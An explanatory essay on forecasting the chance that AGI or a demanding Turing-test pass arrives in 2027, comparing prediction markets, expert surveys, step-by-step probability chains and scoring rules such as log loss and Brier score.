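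The forecasting question closest to a demanding Turing test is Matthew Barnett's on Metaculus, about when an AI will pass a "long, informed, adversarial" version. In August 2025, the median forecast from 174 forecasters was 10 March 2029, and the lower quartile was 12 August 2026. Those dates imply a chance of about 15% a year between them, provided no AI has passed already. By October 2025 the median was two months later. The forecast is old and comes from a small group, but unlike most AGI forecasts, it is about passing this kind of test.

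| Forecaster | Event | Probability for 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasting Research Institute, experts | Most panelists agree AGI exists | About 2% from the median, probably less |
| Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters | The same | 2.3% from the median |
| Metaculus, 2025 | A long, informed, adversarial Turing test | 15% |
| Metaculus | First "general" AI system | 15% to 18% |
| Metaculus | First "weakly general" AI system | 22%, or 33% if nothing earlier qualifies |
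| Shane Legg, if he means the end of 2028 | Minimal AGI | 41% at a constant chance |

### Why the forecasts differ by a factor of twenty

Different definitions explain much of the spread. The panel's AGI has to beat 90% of professionals in every office occupation, while Legg's minimal AGI only has to do what most people typically do. Some forecasts that look like AGI forecasts are about a different event. For example, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) forecasts an "Automated Coder", an AI so useful that the leading company would rather fire its human programmers than stop using AI for coding. A company could reach that point years before or after a machine could pass a two-hour test.

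The definitions can't fully explain the difference between the forecasts, though. The "general" system has to build a model car as well as pass a long Turing test, yet Metaculus users give it about eight times the yearly chance that the experts give an AGI with no physical tasks. The choice of forecasters must matter too. Metaculus users don't have to be experts, and people who expect AGI soon are probably more likely to spend time on questions about it. The institute chose its panelists, many of whom study the economy or public policy. They may know more about how slowly organisations adopt technology and less about the latest models.

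Earlier groups of superforecasters were more sceptical still. In 2022 the institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), in which 80 superforecasters and 89 experts spent four months making forecasts and trying to persuade each other. *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* (Hadshar, 2023) describes the results. A commenter on the forum post *The case for AGI by 2030* puts the median superforecaster's date for AGI at 2081, which implies a probability of about 1.2% a year from 2022. That estimate helps explain why people have usually put the probability for a single year so low, but it predates the models that now pass short Turing tests, so it shouldn't count as a current opinion.

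Wording can change the forecast even when the same group is asked about the same technology. In its 2023 survey, AI Impacts asked some AI researchers when machines would be able to do every *task* better and more cheaply than human workers, and asked others the same about every *occupation*. An occupation is a collection of tasks, so the dates should be close together, but the researchers gave an even chance of the first by 2047 and of the second only by 2116. At a constant annual rate, those dates imply probabilities of 2.8% and 0.7% a year.

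People may imagine something short and well defined when they read "task", but the whole job of a surgeon or teacher, including the parts that are hard to list, when they read "occupation". A forecaster using this survey for 2027 has to decide which picture is closer to the event being forecast. Neither fits very well, because a Turing test is a single task in which the judge can raise any part of human life.

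The survey also varied the question, asking some researchers for the probability of AGI by a given year and others for the year in which a given probability would be reached. The two forms should produce consistent answers, but answers to the fixed-year form tended to imply later dates. Someone who asks friends "What is the chance of AGI by 2027?" should therefore expect a lower probability than answers to "When will the chance reach 10%?" would imply.

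LEAP had a different problem, which was that the Forecasting Research Institute reported predictions of panelists' choices as probabilities of the scenarios themselves. The institute described slow, moderate and rapid scenarios for AI by the end of 2030, and asked respondents what share of panelists would eventually choose each one as the best match. Suppose an expert is certain that progress will be moderate but expects a quarter of her colleagues to call it rapid. She would answer 25% for the rapid scenario, although she gives it no chance. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, criticised the question, including its lack of a "none of these" option. A comment on the institute's *Introducing LEAP* acknowledges that the institute corrected its report.

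The 80% for AGI doesn't have this fault, because the institute asked for the probability that a majority would agree. But the event being forecast is still an opinion, so a panelist could give a high figure because she thinks her colleagues are easily impressed.

### Manifold's year-by-year market

A market with a separate price for each year gives yearly probabilities directly, without conversion from a median. In the "high quality" Turing-test market on Manifold, traders buy shares in the year when a capable system will first exist. The prices add up to 100%, so the price of 2027 is the probability that the date falls in 2027. If shares for 2026 cost 8% and those for 2027 cost 12%, and 2026 ends without a capable system, the one-year probability for 2027 is 12/92, or 13%.

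The page displays an "expected" year, which was 2038 in March 2026, more prominently than the yearly prices. Many readers take it for a median, but it is a mean, which Manifold calculates by multiplying each year by its price and adding up the results. One trader noticed that the expected year was 2031 when the prices for 2025 to 2029 added up to 62%, which put the median no later than 2029. The invented prices below show how the mean can be later than the median.

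| Year | 2027 | 2028 | 2029 | 2030 | 2035 | 2049 or later |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Price | 15% | 20% | 20% | 10% | 10% | 25% |

The median is 2029, when the running total passes 50%, but the 25% at the far end raises the mean to 2034. Someone who mistook 2034 for the median and applied the formula would get about 9% for 2027, while the market price is 15%.

Traders also treat the last year, 2049, as "2049 or later", which one of them says Manifold has confirmed. That year therefore includes all the probability that human-level AI arrives much later or never. If the traders behind the 25% on 2049 actually expect a date around 2080, the true mean is 2042 instead of 2034, but the median and the price for 2027 stay the same. This makes the displayed mean almost useless for forecasting next year.

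One trader sold his shares because he expected that someone would first have to build a model that deceives people and run a test, which would delay the result by years. Without a test, the moderators would have little evidence to judge by, so the price for 2027 reflects both forecasts of the technology and guesses about how Manifold will judge it.

Manifold also has simpler yes-or-no markets. *Will we get AGI before 2028?* stood at 15% in May 2026, and *Will we get AGI before 2029?* at 29% in April. Together they imply a (29 − 15)/85, or 16%, chance of AGI in 2028 if it hasn't arrived before then. If we spread the 15% evenly over the months from May 2026 to the end of 2027, the chance for 2027 is between 9% and 10%. Both markets loosely describe AGI as a system that can learn and reason like a human, and neither requires a Turing test.

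### Real-money contracts on an announcement

Kalshi and Polymarket, the two biggest prediction markets, take real money. Their AGI contracts concern what OpenAI announces. A copy of Kalshi's contract in Solflare's *When will OpenAI achieve AGI?* gives the rule that the answer is yes if OpenAI announces by the deadline that it has attained AGI, with OpenAI itself as the source. In April 2026 the prices were 15% for an announcement before 2027, 26% before 2028 and 44% before 2030. The one-year formula gives

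h for 2027 = (26 − 15) / (100 − 15) = 12.9%

and about 13% a year for 2028 and 2029. Here the constant chance isn't an assumption, because three separate prices happen to imply it.

The prices have to come from the same day. By mid-June, Kalshi's price for an announcement before 2027 had fallen to 5%. Combining that with April's 26% for an announcement before 2028 would give 22% for 2027, but the 26% had probably changed by June too.

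Polymarket's *OpenAI announces it has achieved AGI before 2027?* has a slightly broader rule. The announcement can come from OpenAI or "an official representative of the company", and a consensus of credible news reports can also help settle the contract. ClearMarket's *Will OpenAI announce it has achieved AGI before 2027?*, which compares the rules of such contracts, notes that Polymarket's relies on several sources but has no rule for when they conflict.

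The difference matters for Greg Brockman's remark in September that he thought AGI was here. Brockman, OpenAI's president, is surely an official representative, but he was giving his own opinion and didn't say that the company had created AGI. Someone holding a yes share could argue for a payout on Polymarket, but the argument would be much weaker on Kalshi, where OpenAI has to make the announcement.

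Neither contract requires a machine to pass any test, so the 13% is not a forecast for the Turing-test question.

### What distorts the price of an unlikely event

Traders have less reason to correct a mistaken price when they can't profit from it. Manifold's users can buy its currency, mana, with real money, but they can't withdraw it, only donate it to charity. Many of them still value a good record on the site. But users can hold shares in AGI arriving next year for fun at little cost, and because nobody can make money by betting against them, the price may stay too high.

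On a real-money exchange, a trader who thinks AGI is overpriced has to lock up money to say so. Suppose the true probability is q, the yes price is c, and the deadline is T years away. The trader buys a no share for 1 − c and receives 1 with probability 1 − q. If she could earn a yearly return r elsewhere, the trade is worthwhile only when

c > 1 − (1 − q) / (1 + r)ᵀ

| True probability | Time to deadline | Other investments return 4% | Other investments return 8% |
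|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1 year | 4.8% | 8.3% |
| 1% | 3 years | 12.0% | 21.4% |
| 5% | 1 year | 8.7% | 12.0% |
| 5% | 3 years | 15.5% | 24.6% |

The last two columns show how high the yes price can stay before betting against it pays. With a year to go and a 4% return available elsewhere, an event with a 1% chance can trade at almost 5%, even if every professional knows the chance is 1%. A forecaster therefore can't use market prices to tell a 1% chance from a 4% chance. The problem is smaller on exchanges that pay interest on traders' stakes.

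We can apply the same correction to Kalshi's April prices. If traders can earn a 4% return elsewhere, the price of 15% is compatible with a true probability as low as 12.6%, and the price of 26% with one as low as 20.9%. Using these lower probabilities, the chance for 2027 would be 9.5% instead of 12.9%. The true figure could lie anywhere between the two, since the formula gives only the maximum error in the price.

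AGI may also distort prices in the opposite direction. If people expect it to make everyone rich or cause a disaster, they will care less about winning a bet on it, so they will pay less for a yes share than its expected payout. This probably matters little for a contract that resolves on a press release, but could matter for one that resolves on a machine outperforming every professional.

Price differences between exchanges can persist for similar reasons. Polymarket's price for an announcement before 2027 was 12% on 3 June, and Kalshi's was 5% two weeks later. If both prices had been available at once, a trader could have bought yes on Kalshi for 5 cents and no on Polymarket for 88 cents. She would have paid 93 cents in total and received a dollar if both exchanges resolved the question the same way. If a remark like Brockman's counted on Polymarket but not on Kalshi, she would have lost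 all 93 cents. A profit of 7 cents after half a year may not be worth that risk.

Most AGI markets are also small. Trading on the Polymarket contract totaled about $69,000 by May 2026, whereas The Information reported that bets on the release of one OpenAI model reached nearly $10 million in a week. Sports made up 81% of Kalshi's monthly volume, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday* from January 2026. The column nevertheless trusts prices on large political markets, such as one in which several thousand people had staked $6 million on whether Iran's leader would lose power. There is less reason to trust the price of an AGI contract with about a ninetieth of that money.

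The smallest markets barely count as forecasts. Manifold's copy of the "general AI" question had 23 traders in April 2026 and an expected year of 2036. Its scale runs to 2100, so a few people buying shares in distant years could have moved the mean by a decade.

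## Combining the parts into one probability and scoring it

The surveys and markets imply yearly chances from about 2% to more than 30%, but few of their questions depend on anyone running a Turing test. A forecaster answering the full question for 2027 can split it into steps, estimate the probability of each step assuming the earlier ones have happened, and multiply those probabilities.

### Five steps to a yes in 2027

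The answer is yes only if all of these are true:

1. No system that existed before 2027 was good enough.
2. A capable system appears during 2027. "Capable" here means that well-prepared judges can't tell it from a person in a two-hour conversation.
3. Someone puts it through a qualifying test before the end of the year.
4. It passes.
5. The organisers publish the result, and whoever resolves the question accepts it in time.

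Invented numbers show how the calculation works:

0.9 × 0.4 × 0.1 × 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.0162, or about 1.6%

The first 0.9 leaves a 10% chance that some model from 2026 could already pass if someone tested it. The 0.4 is generous, since it is far above the base rate of about half a percent and more than twice the yearly chance that Metaculus users gave to a "general" AI system. It would suit someone who is very impressed by the progress of 2026 and expects a laboratory to work on imitating people as well as on mathematics.

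A system that judges can't tell from a person gets only a 50% chance of passing because it would fail the Kurzweil–Kapor bet almost half the time on the ranking condition alone. The last 0.9 applies if an announcement or a preprint is enough. Jones and Bergen's study took more than a year to get from preprint to journal, so a question that required peer review would need a much lower figure.

If the question is whether the first *pass* happens in 2027, a model from 2026 can still count. The chance that a capable system is available is then 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.46, which raises the combined probability to 2.1%.

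### Will anyone hold a test?

The lowest of the five numbers is the 10% chance of a test. It has little to do with the technology.

The rules in *A Wager on the Turing Test* provide for a final session in 2029, and anyone who wants an earlier one has to call for it. In each trial, three judges each spend eight hours interviewing and three foils each spend six hours answering, for a total of 42 hours. A session of three trials therefore takes 126 hours of their time, which at $200 an hour would be a modest cost of about $25,000, a little more than the stake.

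Incentives are a bigger obstacle to an early session than money. Kurzweil can count on no more than two sessions before the final one, and machines are improving, so each attempt is worth more to him in 2028 or early 2029 than in 2027. He might still use one early to learn how the judges identify the machine. Kapor has no reason to pay for a session, because an early failure doesn't win him the bet.

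A question like Barnett's accepts any credible test, so more people could organise one. A university group could plausibly run such a test in 2027, though it would need AI experts willing to spend hours as judges and foils.

A capable system must also appear early enough to be tested within the year. Suppose it is equally likely to appear at any point in the year, and a test takes d months to organise and run. The chance that there is enough time is then (12 − d)/12, which is 50% if d is six. The 10% in the calculation could therefore come from multiplying this 50% by a 20% chance that somebody wants to test the system. The result would be 15% if the test took three months, and 5% if it took nine.

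### Two looser questions

Some questions, such as Manifold's "high quality" market, are only about whether a system *could* pass if someone tested it. The forecaster then omits the probabilities for the test, the pass and the publication, which leaves 0.9 × 0.4, or 36%. That is 22 times the answer to the full question, although the forecaster's beliefs about the technology are the same.

The table shows the same calculation for forecasters with different views of the technology. The other numbers are unchanged, except in the last column, where the chance that a test takes place is 90% because somebody has already arranged one for the end of the year.

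| Chance that a capable system appears in 2027 | Could pass if tested | Full question, 10% chance of a test | Full question, test arranged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1.8% | 0.08% | 0.7% |
| 15% | 13.5% | 0.6% | 5.5% |
| 40% | 36% | 1.6% | 15% |
| 90% | 81% | 3.6% | 33% |

A question about whether a leading laboratory *claims* to have AGI needs different steps. An illustrative version might be:

- No earlier claim qualifies: 0.9
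- The laboratory has a system that it could call AGI without ridicule: 0.8
- It makes a formal announcement, not just a remark in an interview: 0.2
- Whoever resolves the question accepts the wording: 0.9

The product is 13%, which is eight times the answer to the full question. It is also about the same as the 2027 figure for OpenAI alone implied by Solflare's copy of Kalshi's April prices. The chance should be higher than that because several laboratories could make the claim.

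Octagon AI's machine-written summary of Kalshi's prices from the same month covers an announcement by any company. The last trades were at 28% for an announcement before 2027 and 50% before 2028, which would imply 31% for 2027. These prices are unreliable because the last trade for an announcement before *April* 2028 was at only 46%, and a later deadline can't have a lower probability than an earlier one. Nobody traded on many days, so some of the prices were probably out of date.

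The probability falls again if other people must agree with the claim. Manifold's *Will AI be officially recognized as ‘AGI’ (Artificial General Intelligence) before the end of 2027?* requires both a laboratory's announcement and a general consensus among independent experts. It stood at 12% in May 2026, with only 15 traders.

### Why the probability is usually low

A single year is a small part of the period in which AGI might arrive. Even someone who is certain that it will come within 20 years, but has no idea when, gives each year a 5% probability on average at the outset. The question also requires the system, the test and the published result to come in that order within the same twelve months.

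Now that machines pass short tests, the probability stays low mainly because a qualifying test has to take place. With a 10% chance of a test, a 50% chance of passing and the two figures of 0.9, the answer can't exceed 4.1%, even if the forecaster is certain that a capable system will appear.

In March 2025, for example, Anthropic told the US government that it expected "powerful AI" in late 2026 or early 2027, with intellectual abilities that match or exceed those of Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* quotes the statement and gives reasons to doubt it. A forecaster who still believed the statement in December 2026, and thought such a system could also imitate an ordinary person, might use the last row of the table. She would give an 81% probability that a system could pass the test in 2027, and less than 4%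 that someone has tested such a system.

The probability for a single year isn't low if the forecaster thinks AGI is close and the question asks only about capability. It also isn't low if the definition is easy to meet, such as Legg's minimal AGI or one that a press release can satisfy, or if someone has already booked a test. The same applies to the Kurzweil–Kapor bet in 2029, when its rules provide for a session.

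### Does multiplying steps force a low answer?

Any chain of probabilities gets smaller as it gets longer, so a forecaster can reach almost any low number by adding steps. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023), in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, provide the best-known example. They entered the essay in an Open Philanthropy contest, and defined transformative AGI as AI that can do nearly all valuable work at human cost or less and that companies have deployed at scale. They listed ten necessary steps:

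| Step | Probability, given the earlier steps |
|---|---|
| Researchers invent the algorithms | 60% |
| AGIs learn faster than humans | 40% |
| Running costs fall below $25 an hour | 16% |
| Cheap, good robots | 60% |
| Massive growth in chips and power | 46% |
| No derailment by regulation | 70% |
| No delay caused by AI | 90% |
| No derailment by war | 70% |
| No derailment by pandemics | 90% |
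| No derailment by depression | 95% |

The product is 0.4%. They admitted that a framework with ten factors is "almost fated to produce low odds", and said it would be unfair if it left out other routes to the same outcome, or if it used a step's ordinary probability instead of its probability given that all the earlier steps have succeeded.

They believed they had avoided both. For example, they assumed that a world on its way to AGI would build chip factories much faster than ours does, but would also face more regulation and a higher risk of war.

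The order of their list still causes a problem. If engineers have built the robots and scaled up the chips by 2043, then no war or depression stopped them. Taken strictly in that order, the last five steps should be close to certain, and the product would be 1.1% instead of 0.4%, which barely changes their conclusion. They concede in a footnote that some steps may make more sense in a different order, and the 46% for chips may already assume no war.

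Small errors in the same direction matter more. If we halve the chance of failure at every step, so that 60% becomes 80% and 90% becomes 95%, the product rises to 12%, thirty times as high. People tend to make this kind of error because they don't raise their estimate for each step enough to reflect success at the earlier ones. Someone who doubted the algorithms, the learning speed and the running costs, and was wrong about all three, should trust her doubts about robots less, but it is hard to imagine being that wrong while filling in a table.

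The five steps for 2027 are just as sensitive. Halving every chance of failure raises the combined probability from 1.6% to 26%, largely because the chance of a test rises from 10% to 55%. The forecaster can't tell from the arithmetic which figure is right, and so has to look for the two errors directly.

The resolution criteria may allow other routes to a yes. The longer Metaculus questions accept a confident, credible statement by the developers in place of a test. If the full question also allowed this, and there was a 30% chance that the makers of a capable system would make such a statement, that route would contribute 0.9 × 0.4 × 0.3, or 10.8%. The test would add about 1.1% from the cases in which they made no such statement, for a total of 12%. A forecaster who only multiplied the five steps would therefore be too low by a factor of seven.

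The steps also affect one another. In an ordinary year the chance of a two-hour test with expert judges might be 5%, because there is little point in testing a machine that would obviously fail. Once a machine seems likely to pass, its makers, Kurzweil and some researchers have a reason to arrange a test, so the calculation should use the higher chance of a test in that situation. Anyone paying for a test will probably try the machine in private first, so a machine that reaches a formal test should also have a better chance of passing than one chosen at random.

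A comparison with a direct forecast can show which step needs another look. The 2025 forecasts on Metaculus implied about 15% a year for Barnett's test. His pass mark is forgiving. With five foils and three independent judges, a machine that nobody can tell from a person would satisfy at least two of the judges 93% of the time, so its chance of passing should be about 0.9. Using the 46% chance that a capable system is available, the calculation reaches 15% only if the chance of a test is about 40%:

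0.46 × 0.4 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.149

If a forecaster finds 40% far too high, she has a specific reason to disagree with Metaculus. If 40% seems reasonable to her, her own figure for the test was too low.

The test is a required part of the full question, unlike some steps in longer chains, so a human-level machine that nobody tests doesn't count as a yes. Multiplying the probabilities is the right method here, provided that each one is conditional on the earlier steps having succeeded.

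### Choosing between 1% and 5%

A scoring rule turns a forecast and an outcome into a number, so that forecasters can compare their results. *Proper Scoring Rules* (2026) gives the formulas for three of them. If Y is 1 for yes and 0 for no, and the forecast is q, the penalty is

- absolute loss: |Y − q|
- Brier score: (Y − q)²
- log loss: −Y log q − (1 − Y) log(1 − q)

Absolute loss is a bad choice for unlikely events. If the true chance is p and the forecast is q, the expected penalty is p(1 − q) + (1 − p)q, which is smallest at q = 0 whenever p is below one half. A forecaster who believes the chance is 5% would therefore do best by entering 0%. The other two rules are *proper*, meaning that she gets the best expected score by entering the probability she believes.

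Metaculus uses the log score, which is log loss with the sign reversed, so higher is better. It prefers this to the Brier score because the log score is more sensitive when probabilities are below 10% or above 90%. If the event happens, a forecast of 0.1% gets a Brier penalty only 2% larger than a forecast of 1% does, but a log penalty 50% larger.

| Forecast | Log score if the answer is no | Log score if the answer is yes |
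|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | −0.001 | −6.91 |
| 1% | −0.010 | −4.61 |
| 5% | −0.051 | −3.00 |

A forecaster who says 1% instead of 5% gains 0.041 if the answer is no and loses 1.609 if it is yes. The two forecasts do equally well on average when

p × 1.609 = (1 − p) × 0.041

which gives p = 2.5%. Below that, 1% is the better forecast, and above it, 5% is. (With the Brier score the break-even point is 3%.)

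Yearly results won't quickly show whether 1% or 5% is the better forecast. Ten "no" years in a row have a probability of 0.99¹⁰, or 90%, if the yearly chance is 1%, and 0.95¹⁰, or 60%, if it is 5%. Such a run therefore favours 1% by a factor of only 1.5. A single "yes" favours 5% by a factor of five, so it takes 39 years of "no" to cancel one "yes".

A forecaster can learn faster by answering many questions about unlikely events. If a hundred independent questions all resolved to no, the results would favour a probability of 1% per question over 5% by a factor of about 60. But this tests how well she handles small probabilities in general, and she could be good at forecasting rare events in politics and still be wrong about AI.

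For 2027, a forecaster has to choose a probability by working through the steps. In the worked example, a 25% chance of a capable system gives an answer of 1%. Even if a capable system were certain, the answer would be only 4.1%. Reaching 5% requires a higher chance that a test is held, about 31% if the other numbers, including the 25%, stay the same. So a forecaster deciding between 1% and 5% should find out whether anyone is planning a test, and under which rules, before reading about another benchmark. If she finds nothing, 1% to 2% is easier to defend than 5%. News that a university had recruited expert judges for a test that autumn would justify going well above 5%.

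### Questions that have closed

Forecasters have been asking one-year questions about AGI for long enough that some have closed:

| Question | Earlier forecast | Later forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metaculus: a major laboratory claims AGI in 2025 | 5% (October 2025) | 1% (November 2025) | No |
| Manifold: AGI before 2026 | 5% (April 2025) | 1.1% (November 2025) | No AGI, judging by the market on 2027 |
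| Manifold: AGI before 2027 | 19% (April 2025) | 3% (May 2026) | Open until the end of 2026 |

The first question is Metaculus' *Will a major AI lab claim in 2025 that they have developed AGI?* (2024). In October, the middle half of its 355 forecasters gave probabilities from 2% to 10%. A month later, the page for the question by Beck (2024) showed 1%. Some of that fall was due to there being less time left for anyone to make a claim. The "no" outcome comes from an identically worded copy that Metaculus ran in a tournament for AI forecasters.

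Manifold's markets on AGI before 2024 and before 2025 both resolved to no. The market on AGI before 2026 reached its deadline at the end of 2025. *Will we get AGI before 2027?*, which uses the same description of AGI, was still trading at 3% in May 2026. Its price would have been close to 100% if traders had thought a qualifying system already existed.

Metaculus asked a related question, whether OpenAI would claim within 30 days that GPT-5 was AGI, and resolved it as "no." The RAND Forecasting Initiative asked whether a government would declare by a July 2026 deadline that its country had achieved AGI, and the deadline apparently passed without such a declaration.

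Questions about announcements in 2026 remain open until the end of December. The Information reported, apparently in late 2025, that Kalshi and Polymarket put the chance of OpenAI announcing AGI the following year at 11% to 15%. The 2026 questions will be harder to settle than the 2025 ones because of what OpenAI's president said in September.

In the record, people who gave low probabilities scored well and prices fell as deadlines approached, but this doesn't prove that the probabilities were right. Three years of "no" are 97% likely if the yearly chance is 1% and 61% likely if it is 15%, so they favour the lower figure by a factor of only 1.6. Several questions about the same year add little evidence, because a single breakthrough could have changed all the answers.

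Forecasts made late in the year also deserve little credit, because anyone could see by November 2025 that a claim before New Year was unlikely. Metaculus reduces this problem by averaging scores over the time a question is open, so a high forecast in the spring still hurts the score of someone who drops to 1% late in the year. Manifold's 5% in April 2025 may not have reflected a broad consensus, since the comments show that one trader moved the price from 10% to 5% with a single purchase of 4,000 mana.

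A larger record exists for other one-year predictions about AI. State of AI Report's *AI predictions for 2027* (2026) lists 69 predictions that this annual review has graded since 2018. Of these, 33 came true, 13 came partly true and 23 did not, a success rate of 48%, or 57% if a partial success counts as half. The predictions came without probabilities. Most concerned things that seemed likely enough to be interesting, such as investments, lawsuits and new products, so the success rate shouldn't carry over to AGI. The 2026 edition includes AGI among its open predictions, but the entire entry is "AGI 2027", with no criteria for grading it.

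### Errors to check for

Before entering a probability, a forecaster should check that the definition hasn't changed since the forecasts she is comparing hers with were made. After the creator of Manifold's yearly AGI markets deleted their account, traders argued about whether a Turing test, a "drop-in remote worker" or the ability to learn from experience should decide the outcome. In November 2025 a moderator tied the 2027 market to another market, "In what specific year will we hit AGI?" The 2027 market resolves no if that one resolves no for every year up to the deadline, but if it resolves yes for any of those years, the moderators still have to examine the details.

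The edit can only turn a yes into a no, so part of the fall from 19% to 3% may reflect the new rules. One trader thought people sold because they expected moderators to be more conservative than the creator. Others attributed the fall to fading excitement about OpenAI's o3 model.

Definitions can also become looser. State of AI Report counted as a success its prediction that a large AI company would acquire *or build* a business making chips for running AI models. According to its notes, the words "or builds" come from a later edition.

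Deadlines are easy to misread. "AGI before 2027" closes on 31 December 2026, so its price of 3% excludes 2027. A forecast for 2027 also needs the market on AGI before 2028, which stood at 15% in May. Subtracting the first price from the second gives about 12% for 2027 itself, four times the figure from the 2026 market alone.

Which event has to meet the deadline also matters. RAND's question depended on when a government made its declaration, so a system built in May but announced in August would have come too late. State of AI Report grades its predictions when the next edition comes out, usually in the autumn, so a system that appears in November 2027 could miss the grading of "AGI 2027" and still count for a question about the calendar year.

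The probability that something happens by a certain date can be mistaken for the probability that it happens in a particular year. In October 2025, Barnett's question on whether Kurzweil will win his bet stood at 85%, while in July a Manifold market on the same bet had been at 60%. Both figures cover every year up to the end of 2029. Spread evenly, 85% would mean about 36% a year, but an even spread makes no sense because the final session is in 2029. A forecaster can agree with the 85% and still put 2027 at 2%, for example by giving 2% to 2026, 2% to 2027, 10% to 2028 and 83% to 2029, where each figure assumes that Kurzweil has not already won. Together, these leave about a 15% chance that he loses.

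A small probability shouldn't be rounded to zero, because reporting 0.4% as 0% claims that the event is impossible. Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* explains that a forecast of 0% on something that then happens gets a log score of minus infinity, which no number of good forecasts can offset. A forecast of 0% also can't be raised by even a convincing test result, because multiplying odds of zero by any likelihood ratio gives zero.

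Rounding down to Metaculus' minimum of 0.1% also lowers the expected score. If the true chance is 1.6%, a forecast of 0.1% scores on average 0.030 points worse than the correct forecast, while a forecast of 5% scores 0.016 points worse, even though 5% is further from 1.6%.
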